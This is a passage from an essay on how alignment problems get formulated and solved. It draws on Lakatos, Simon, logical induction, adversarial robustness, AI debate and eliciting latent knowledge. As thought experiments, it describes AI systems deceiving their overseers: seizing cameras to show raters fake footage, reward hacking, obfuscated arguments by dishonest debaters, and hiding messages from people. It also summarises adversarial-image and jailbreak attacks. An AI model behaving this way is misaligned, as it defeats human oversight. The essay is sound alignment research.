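2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs 5 diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
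3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The proof is persuasive, but the formula fails for some solids. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* mentions a picture frame and a "crested cube" (a small cube on top of a larger one). Counting their parts shows the failure, and going back to the proof shows why it happens.

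| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | What goes wrong in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Nothing |
| Picture frame made of four bars, with the corner joints counted as edges | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | The surface won't stretch flat after one face is gone, because of the hole |
| Crested cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | The first line across the ring-shaped face leaves it in one piece, so it adds an edge but no face |

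A mathematician can reject the counterexample by declaring that a picture frame was never a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. This saves the formula but teaches nothing. Lakatos prefers to keep the counterexample and look for the step of the proof that it violates. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist (2009)* calls that step the guilty lemma, an assumption hidden until the counterexample exposed it. In Currie's notation, the conjecture ∀x(Px → Qx), that every polyhedron satisfies the formula, becomes ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ includes the conditions the proof needs. For Euler's formula, those conditions are that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed, and that a line drawn across any face divides it in two.

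Someone given the original task, to prove the formula for all polyhedra, could only have refuted the formula. The person who set the task had no reason to sort solids by whether they can be stretched flat, because that property matters only for this particular proof. Once the new conditions exist, though, the problem can be handed to someone else. Later in the dialogue, a pupil named Epsilon sets out to prove the improved theorem in vector algebra, which he can do without having taken part in the earlier argument. He insists that his work starts only where the improving stops.

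It is less certain how far the lesson extends. Lakatos presents the dialogue as a "distilled" history, with the real events in the footnotes, and most of his examples concern this one conjecture. Fermat's Last Theorem kept the same wording for more than 350 years, probably because it used concepts that were already precise, such as whole numbers and powers. "Polyhedron" was a familiar word that nobody had tested on strange cases, and "honesty" and "deception" are more like it than like Fermat's terms. A model that answers every pressured question with "some people say" is a counterexample for the MASK benchmark, as the picture frame was for the conjecture, and the benchmark's designers face the same choice between excluding the case and learning from it.

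### Well-structured pieces

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepts much of this description but is still optimistic about what machines can do. He wanted to know whether AI methods could work on vague problems. He calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has a definite test for solutions that a machine can apply, a defined space of possible states and moves, and a practicable amount of computation. Hardly any real problem meets these criteria. Even in chess, the best move is well defined only in principle. In practice, a program has to maximise an approximate score, and the opponent's reply then changes the problem. Simon thinks that all problems in the world start out ill structured and become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver.

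His main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size, some wishes and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody could list all the materials and shapes the architect might consider. But when working on the heating system, the architect recalls definite requirements, such as an indoor temperature of 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and has a fairly clear engineering problem until another part of the house comes up. The task as a whole is ill structured, but the architect works on small, well-structured parts of it and adds the structure along the way by remembering things and looking them up.

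Organisations do the same on a larger scale. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1920s account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord set the speed, range, armament and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew a rough hull, engineers placed the machinery and ordnance experts placed the guns, and specialists in torpedoes, electricity, signals and navigation followed. Some fourteen departments helped settle the details, each with a reasonably clear task. They discovered only then that their requirements overlapped and that the ship couldn't have the best of everything. Murray considered reconciling these requirements the most difficult stage, and the departments did it by compromise around a table.

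The battleship example supports delegation, but not strong separability. The First Sea Lord could hand over the design without knowing how to build a turret, but no single statement at the start contained the compromises. Simon acknowledges that when designers work in pieces, they neglect the connections between parts and undo earlier decisions without noticing. The order of work also affects the result. An architect who begins with the facade will produce a different house from one who begins with the floor plan. Alignment research has the Admiralty's difficulty in a worse form. Designers can see from the drawings that a battleship can't carry its guns, but a mistaken assumption shared by ten safety studies is harder to notice because their results will agree.

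Simon also answers claim A directly. Critics of early AI programs said that the real problem-solving happens when people structure the problem, before the program starts. He and Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first of several similar tasks would be difficult, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. That is plainly false of chess, where a player who knows how to represent a position still finds the next one hard. The reply is effective against the idea that solving is trivial, which claim B requires. It is weaker where each new problem needs a new structure, which Rittel and Webber say is normal for wicked problems. Simon also grants that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and "only a fraction" into solving them afterwards, though he gives no figures.

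### Christiano's alternating method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has tried to turn alignment into a problem a theorist could solve. His *AI alignment topics*, a list for outside researchers seeking funding, defines alignment as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. He limits the funding to existential risks from irreversible, unintended effects of AI, and to work that helps alignment more than it helps AI in general. He excludes short-term harms and interactions with other technologies. These boundaries are fairly clear, but a researcher couldn't use them to tell whether a given algorithm succeeds.

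In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano narrows the goal. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developer and resists correction. He wants a training algorithm that remains competitive with unsafe ones, and for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how it produces such a system. This has to hold in the worst case, whatever neural networks turn out to be like. He considers the "real" alignment problem messy and practical, but the worst-case version more like a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Rittel and Webber would call this taming the problem. It lets researchers reject most algorithms without building them, but ARC acknowledges that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

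Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and telling a story about how it fails. In his simplest proposal, an AI system predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses a plan that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that covertly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and shows the raters fake footage that they like.

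An obvious remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss, as iterated amplification, debate and several related methods do in different ways. But the system may also predict events that no camera records, such as what code is running on a computer. If it learned to predict them through a process too complex to break into parts, the assistants can't reconstruct that knowledge, and the raters again can't detect the fiction.

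Another proposal, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that a person can understand with help. Christiano imagined a system that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its camera data directly from the simulation. A person could predict the videos from facts about atoms alone, so the search would not need to include facts about anything people care about. He then noticed that such a system was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But a system whose model was alien to people without being atomic would cause the same difficulty.

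Each round changed the question as well as the answer. At first the raters seemed to need only a good view of the outcome. After the camera story they needed help understanding what they saw, and after the story about hidden code they needed access to things the system could predict but no video would show. Christiano sometimes revises the problem more openly. If every algorithm seems to fail, he checks whether the failure stories contradict anything he knows about the world, and may add an assumption that excludes some of them. The teacher in Lakatos's classroom does much the same with a guilty lemma.

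The test for success stays vague throughout. Christiano calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has defined what makes a failure story plausible or which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on. When a reader, Rohin Shah, asked how he decides that a failure story is good enough to give up on an algorithm, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He still believes that researchers are moving towards a precise problem, as early cryptographers did. They used to tell stories about how an attacker might learn something about a secret, and gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message tells an attacker with limited computing power nothing useful about its contents. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Theorists usually get through this stage quickly,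 and they can specify a graph completely, while a story about the world always leaves something out.

More recently, ARC has stated a much narrower problem exactly, in its "matching sampling principle." One can estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs, E f_θ(x) with x drawn from N(0, I), by running it on many inputs, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. The principle states that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks. ARC has found a method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network.

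An outside solver could take up the same task for another architecture without having followed any of the earlier reasoning, since anyone can compare the accuracy and running time of two estimators. But the solver couldn't tell from that comparison whether better estimates will help prevent deception. Christiano also expects the applied work that follows a good algorithm on paper to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, which is evidence against claim A if work is measured in hours.

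### The order of discovery in logical induction

Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, allows a closer test because the work produced both an exact definition and an algorithm that satisfies it. It addresses the problem that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't computed the digit can't be that certain.

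In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write that a major obstacle in research on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Instead, researchers listed properties that good reasoning ought to have. For example, a computer should be able to carry it out, its beliefs should become consistent given unlimited time, and it should give a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7. Such lists are a poor statement of the task because their items can conflict. Nobody can fully satisfy both consistency and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, without already knowing every logical consequence of what they believe.

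Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single criterion, which they explain using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience (2017)*, a shorter companion paper, requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. This means that no trader who calculates reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount should be able to make unlimited profits from the reasoner's beliefs.

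For example, suppose that the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell one share at a time, waiting for a proof to settle each digit before selling the next. The trader would collect 50 cents per share and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents. The profits would grow without limit, so the reasoner violates the criterion. At a price of 10 cents, the average gain would be zero.

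As Scott Garrabrant remembers the origins of the definition and the algorithm, he proposed a way of assigning the probabilities in 2013 and worked on it with Abram Demski, who had a better proposal. They gave up Garrabrant's proposal in 2014 after noticing that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. Nobody had listed avoiding this as a requirement, but the behavior was obviously wrong. Garrabrant then set a narrower goal, the Benford test, which requires the reasoner's probabilities to converge to the right frequency when a series of statements looks random to every fast program. In March 2015, after several months of failed attempts, he found an ugly algorithm that passed.

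That algorithm didn't obviously settle on stable probabilities for any single statement, while Demski's approach did. The new goal was an algorithm with both properties. In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realised that both were special cases of one condition: no gambler with finite wealth who sees the probabilities and chooses when to bet can achieve infinite returns. On the same day, he and Jessica Taylor showed how to construct a market that satisfied this condition for gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices, and checked that this was enough. The group spent the next six months tidying the theory and hardly had to improve the algorithm.

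The definition came only hours before the final algorithm, and after several earlier algorithms whose successes and defects suggested it. Counting everything until that walk as formulation, and therefore formulation as nearly all of the work, would be too generous to claim A, because much of the time went into solving narrower problems, and the last step was quick partly because Taylor recognised a technique from earlier research. A critic could count the same months as solving with about as much justification. The history gives claim A clear support only in the sense of value, since most of the properties people had wanted from the list follow from the one criterion.

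Inductive coherence is a small example of strong separability. Garrabrant defined this property in July 2015, hoping it would bring the two approaches closer together, but he knew of no algorithm that had it. A couple of months later his colleague Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's algorithm did, which solved the problem as Garrabrant had stated it. But inductive coherence was only an intermediate step, and the decision to pursue it depended on what had already failed. The final result leaves room for further work of this kind, since Garrabrant and colleagues call their criterion a partial solution and their algorithm impractical.

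### Which failures come back

Both alignment cases support weak separability for the problem as a whole and strong separability for some of its parts. In 2014, nobody could have written the logical induction criterion into a task statement. If Christiano had used his simplest proposal as the specification and asked for plans that look good to human raters, a capable solver could have satisfied it with a fake video.

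However, these researchers mostly solved problems they had stated themselves, so they learned of each failure at once. When people instruct an AI agent, one party has to learn of a failure from the other. A refutation like the picture frame is easy to communicate, because anyone can count its edges. The failure is harder to detect in the fake video, which looks like success to the raters. A high score reached by reward hacking also looks like success, and researchers have to notice an agent's exploit before they can revise the test environment in response. Weak separability therefore still needs a client who can recognise a bad result, as Wentworth argued, although the client no longer has to foresee it.

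People can make this easier by explicitly asking for failures. A task statement could reward one agent for raising an honesty score and another for finding answers that score well but mislead the reader. Christiano's method already divides the work this way and counts a failure story as a result in its own right. Someone then has to decide whether a story is plausible enough to justify changing the problem. Christiano describes a working habit for making that decision but doesn't give a rule.

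## What followed when people stated alignment problems precisely?

If only easy work remained once a problem was stated precisely, researchers who had a precise statement years ago should have finished by now. Three research programmes are old enough to test this. Their goals are to build image classifiers that resist small malicious changes to the image, to use debates between AI systems to supervise answers that people can't judge alone, and to make a model report what it knows. People did nearly all the work in each, so the results show how hard these problems are for human experts, but not how well AI agents would do on them.

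### Adversarial robustness

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, yet the network then misclassified them. This was worrying because similar networks were coming into use in cars, face recognition and malware detection. Researchers proposed many defences over the next few years, but usually couldn't say which attacks a defence ruled out.

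Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the concern with a single objective:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the source of such pairs. The network's parameters are θ, and the loss L is high when the network is wrong. An attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S. In the most common version, S contains every change that shifts each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

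The objective also suggests a training method. For a picture of a horse, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random permitted change to the picture.
2. Calculate, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction, and pull back any that has exceeded the limit.
4. Repeat this several times, often ten.
5. Train the network to call the resulting picture a horse.

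Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attack. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the figure was above 89%. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

The problem was stated precisely, but nobody could compute the score exactly, because finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard in general. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly, so a weak attack overstates how robust a defence is. By 2018, three papers by Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests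 every model with the same four attacks in sequence. It excluded some kinds of defence, such as those that add randomness, because these often defeat the standard attacks without making the model more robust.

The table uses the list of models that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. This list omits a few leaderboard entries. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

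| Published by the end of | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00% | 94.78% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The gain from 2019 to 2024 is about 14 percentage points, most of it in 2020 and 2023. Progress then seems to have stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's 98 models at this setting, and the newest dated from 2024. It gives one of them a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the software's list has what appears to be the same model at 73.10%, but the overall trend is the same with either figure.

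Much of the later gain came from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model in the table on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also measured how robustness grows with model size, data and image quality, and extrapolated that it levels off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. That estimate extends far beyond anything they ran, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work left after formulating a problem is easy.

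Bartoldson and colleagues also found a flaw in how the problem was stated. They showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under attack is also only about 90%. The study was small, so this figure is approximate. Some permitted changes make a picture of a horse stop looking like a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer. The benchmark wrongly assumed that a change within the limit never alters what the picture shows, and this assumption was the equivalent of Lakatos's guilty lemma. Researchers had worked on the precisely stated objective for seven years before they had a model strong enough to reveal the error.

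The score also leaves out how much accuracy a model loses on unaltered images when it is made robust. Bunzel compared 96 of these models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images. A developer who reads only the robust accuracy can't tell whether the protection is worth that loss.

### The wrong threat?

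A more basic objection is that the permitted set S never described the threat that mattered. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a convincing example of a real product that an attacker would have reason to attack with changes nobody could notice, and found none.

People who illegally stream a boxing match alter the video to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers tolerate cropping and ugly borders. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Malware writers can change their code in any way that keeps it working. Researchers most often cited the example of a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also fall over in the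 wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

The mathematical limit also doesn't match what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it changes many colour values by large amounts, so it would exceed the limit. A researcher could therefore solve the stated problem and still leave many subtle attacks possible, as well as all the crude ones.

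Defenders of the benchmark most often reply that resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness, even if it isn't sufficient. This is true of a classifier that has to withstand every possible attack, since those attacks include small changes. It is weaker as a claim about security. If a car stops safely when its camera is wrong, its makers have dealt with the danger without solving the classifier's problem. And if making the classifier more robust causes it to misread ordinary signs more often, the change may make the car worse.

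*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study robustness that doesn't depend on attackers. A network can outperform people on ordinary images yet do no better than random guessing after changes that wouldn't mislead an uninformed person. Robustness therefore measures something about machine vision that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute this, because they criticise only work that claims to improve security.

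Croce and colleagues add that robust models are also useful for other purposes, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. The evidence for wider benefits is mixed. Training against attacks helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but on images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model in their software's demonstration scored 74.4%, while three robust ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

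In another reply, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), four researchers who have broken many defences, argue in *Position* that a field that can't solve a small formal problem has little hope with a large vague one. By their account, the bounded problem is still largely unsolved, and most of the field has moved on to language models, where even the questions are less clear. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. There is no formal definition of "harmful", so researchers ask another language model to judge. The input has no natural limit either, because a model shouldn't give bomb-making instructions no matter what the user types. Automated searches found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but human experts still beat them at attacking language models when Rando and colleagues wrote.

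Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different products. The exact objective gave researchers a shared measure and a way to expose false claims, and it probably taught them a good deal about neural networks. It gave the designers of secure systems much less. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by about 2020. If even a small share of those researchers had wanted to protect real systems, an early decision about S misdirected many years of work. This supports claim A if work is measured by its value, but counts against it if work is measured in hours. Mądry and colleagues took the form of their objective from robust optimisation, an existing branch of mathematics, and researchers have now been trying to satisfy it for most of a decade.

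### Debate

People who train AI systems by rating their answers need to tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed a way to help. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, a person judges which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

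They made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge is a computer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question. It can settle problems in the class NP if a single AI system supplies a solution to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

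A logical puzzle illustrates why a second debater helps so much. Suppose that the question is whether

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

is true, where every variable is 0 or 1. In words, is there a choice of x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, that makes φ true? With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. In a debate, the side that says "true" picks x₁, the opponent picks x₂, and they continue in turn. The judge then puts the chosen values into φ and checks it once. If the statement is true, the side defending it can answer every move and win. If it is false, the opponent can.

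The result assumes that both debaters find the best move every time, which for the hardest problems in PSPACE probably takes exponential time. It also assumes a judge who never errs on the final check. In a small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. This showed that debate can help a weak judge, but the task had little resemblance to a difficult argument.

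Beth Barnes and Christiano tried debates between people and in 2020 described an obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error, without either side knowing where it is. In a made-up example, a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater has run a fast test and knows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factor. The dishonest debater splits the claim into two, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. One of these must be false, and the honest debater has to say which. The debate continues on that half, which the dishonest debater splits again. After about 1,000 splits a single candidate remains, and the honest debater has almost certainly chosen a wrong half along the way.

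In this case a judge could run the fast test. An argument about economics or the safety of an AI system may have no such shortcut. The honest debater can then say only that the argument must be wrong somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

The 2018 theorem remains true, because a perfect debater would find the factor. But it left out how much computation an honest debater needs. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2023) included this in the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They consider a question that could be answered by a long step-by-step procedure in which some steps need human judgement. One debater carries out the procedure, and the other may dispute a step, which the judge then checks. They prove that the honest side needs only about as much computation as the procedure itself, even against an opponent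 with exponentially more. The judge needs to supply only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the procedure is. If those judgements are uncertain, the result also requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to small errors in them.

The theorem applies when a procedure of manageable length exists and the honest debater can carry it out. An AI system might have no such procedure if it recognises a good answer from experience, as a doctor may recognise an illness at a glance.

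In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change the roles so that a prover divides a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. To win, the prover has to identify an estimate that is too high or too low. With the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that the factor is equally likely to be in either half, and the prover can't show that this is wrong because it doesn't know where the factor is. An honest estimator therefore no longer has to find an error that its opponent couldn't find either.

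The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that slightly different probabilities wouldn't reverse the conclusion. The argument about the prime fails this condition after many divisions. Each tiny range almost certainly contains no factor, yet one of them does, which makes the claim false. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only if the true answer has a stable argument behind it, and nobody knows how many important questions have such an answer.

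| Result | What it establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | A judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE | Both sides play perfectly, and the judge checks the last step correctly |
| Obfuscated arguments, 2020 | An honest debater with limited computation may be unable to locate an error | None, since this is an obstacle found in practice |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | The honest side can win with moderate computation against a far stronger opponent | A step-by-step procedure of manageable length exists, and uncertain judgements have limited effect |
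| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | The honest side can win with computation comparable to its opponent's | The argument is stable |

Experiments with language models give some support to the general idea. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without help. However, the debaters could quote the story, so the judge had reliable evidence that may be missing in harder cases.

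A larger gap remains between the theorems and a safe system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four things a developer would have to show about an AI research agent trained through debate: that the agent has become good at debating, that success in debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its setting tolerates some errors. The theorems bear mainly on the second. After seven years, researchers have a much better protocol and a list of further problems, several of which are about training and haven't been stated precisely.

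### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC, turned Christiano's camera story, in which people choose plans by their predicted videos, into a problem for others to solve. In this version, the AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a part of it called the predictor forecasts the videos. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the video it predicts would still appear to show the diamond in place.

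The task is to train a second component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers for ordinary cases, but two different reporters would fit these examples equally well. A direct translator gives the answer represented in the predictor's internal state, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and nobody has labels for those cases.

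ARC turned Christiano's alternation between proposals and failure stories into a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a plausible case in which it produces a human simulator. One such case defeats the proposal, even if the method would usually work. For example, a builder might favour the simplest reporter, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker could reply that the predictor's concepts may be so foreign that translating them would take more code than modelling a human observer.

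The rule let outsiders make progress quickly, at least in finding out what fails. ARC ran a prize contest in January and February 2022 and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No proposal solved the problem. One popular idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help another AI system, on the theory that true information is more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. A reporter could defeat this by hiding messages to the other system in answers that still mislead people.

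The contest is some evidence for weak separability, because strangers could understand the task from a long document, propose methods and often anticipate the objections. It is also evidence against claim B, since hundreds of attempts at a carefully described task produced no solution. A defender of claim B can fairly object that the vault problem wasn't stated precisely, because someone still had to judge whether a counterexample was plausible. But it was clear enough for ARC to tell participants why each approach failed.

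Researchers who dropped the worst-case rule got further. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could often recover the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. These results are encouraging, but Mallen and Belrose had planted the false answers themselves, and nothing guarantees that a powerful model would represent the truth in a form that simple classifiers can read. ARC had set its rule to exclude solutions that depend on the model doing so.

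In late 2022 ARC itself moved to a different question and proposed looking for the reason behind a model's output. Ordinarily, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, the same video appears for a different reason. A system that noticed the difference could raise an alarm without translating anything. This requires an exact account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu began work on one in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which studies estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. This programme led to ARC's recent problem of estimating a network's average output without running it on many samples.

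ARC now has a more precise problem than it had in 2021, and a solution for one simple kind of network. It made this progress by working on questions further from the vault problem. To solve that problem, ARC would still have to extend the better estimates for random networks to trained ones, get explanations from them, and then distinguish the real diamond from a picture. None of these steps is certain to work.

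### Was the remainder easy?

Solving the problem wasn't easy in any of the three cases. The leading defence on CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of the images, the guarantees for debate depend on conditions that may not hold, and the worst-case version of the vault problem has no known solution. One could reply, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, that these weren't yet the right formulations, but for robustness this explains only part of the difficulty. Correcting the faulty labels would lower the target from 100% to about 90%, and the best model would still be about 16 points short.

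Other precisely stated problems had manageable solutions. Rando and colleagues mention machine unlearning, which originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. Researchers found exact methods for this. People then wanted language models to forget whole subjects, such as everything useful for building biological weapons, while remaining good at biology. No single example contains that knowledge, so the original definition doesn't apply and the exact methods don't solve the new problem.

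The opposing view, that clarity brings steady progress, fits the evidence better, though not equally well in every case. It fits the debate results best, because each paper stated its assumptions clearly enough for later researchers to see which one to remove. In robustness, progress was measurable, but it came in bursts and grew to require very large resources. For the vault problem, a clear statement led mainly to quick refutations.

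Part of the difference is whether partial success counts under each statement. A classifier that resists 66% of attacks is a small but real improvement on one that resists 60%. A debate theorem can be improved to cover more questions or require less computation. Under ARC's rule, a method that works in nine worlds out of ten gets no credit. That may be the right standard for a system that gets only one chance, but it leaves researchers without a score they can raise gradually. How people formulate a problem therefore affects the pace of the work as well as its goal, and the statement that allows the fastest progress may also allow the failures they most wanted to prevent.

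### Which problems receive a precise statement?

Any argument from such histories faces a selection problem. Researchers may write a precise statement of a problem because they already see how to work on it. Suppose a field has 100 problems, of which 20 are tractable. Researchers write precise statements for 16 of the tractable problems and 4 of the other 80, and eventually solve every tractable problem and nothing else. They would then solve 80% of the precisely stated problems and 5% of the rest, even if writing the statements had contributed nothing.

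The cases show some signs that the problems people stated precisely were already easier to solve. Limits on pixel changes suit the standard tools of machine learning, which can follow the loss step by step towards an image that the model handles worse. Mądry and colleagues emphasise that this inner problem, finding the worst allowed change, turned out to be surprisingly tractable. RobustBench then excluded defences that its attacks couldn't evaluate reliably. Debate could use definitions and proof techniques that complexity theorists had developed decades earlier. Researchers found the exact criterion for logical induction only hours before the final algorithm, when they were already close to success.

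Selection can also favor hard problems. Rando and colleagues report the view that researchers chose bounded perturbations partly because they were hard enough to drive progress. ARC chose the vault problem because it seemed to contain a central difficulty of alignment, and it then proved hard to solve. So the precisely stated problems aren't simply the easy ones. Problems famous for being hard also attract attention, so any short list of histories, including this one, is a poor sample for estimating how often clear statements lead to solutions.

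Comparing the same problem before and after someone stated it precisely avoids part of this difficulty. Before 2017, new defences against adversarial images kept appearing and quickly failing. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained on their objective withstood many later attacks, and Croce and colleagues describe it as a widely accepted defence. This suggests that stating the problem precisely helped. Yet other researchers kept publishing defences that soon failed, even though they had the same definition of success, and the results became easier to trust only after a standard set of attacks was available. Computers also got faster and datasets larger in the same years, so the comparison can't isolate how much the precise statement contributed.

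## How do AI agents perform on alignment problems that people have stated for them?

In those three programmes, people both stated the problems and worked on them. In 2026, three groups of researchers tried having people write the task statement and AI agents come up with ideas, run the experiments and report the results. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave their agents problems with a numerical score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and asked for papers good enough for a leading conference.

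### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels training data for a larger, more capable model. Some of its labels are wrong. A strong model that learned to reproduce them exactly would be no better than its teacher. If it treats the labels as rough evidence of what the task is, though, it can draw on knowledge it already has and do better. This arrangement is called weak-to-strong supervision, and its usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

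PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

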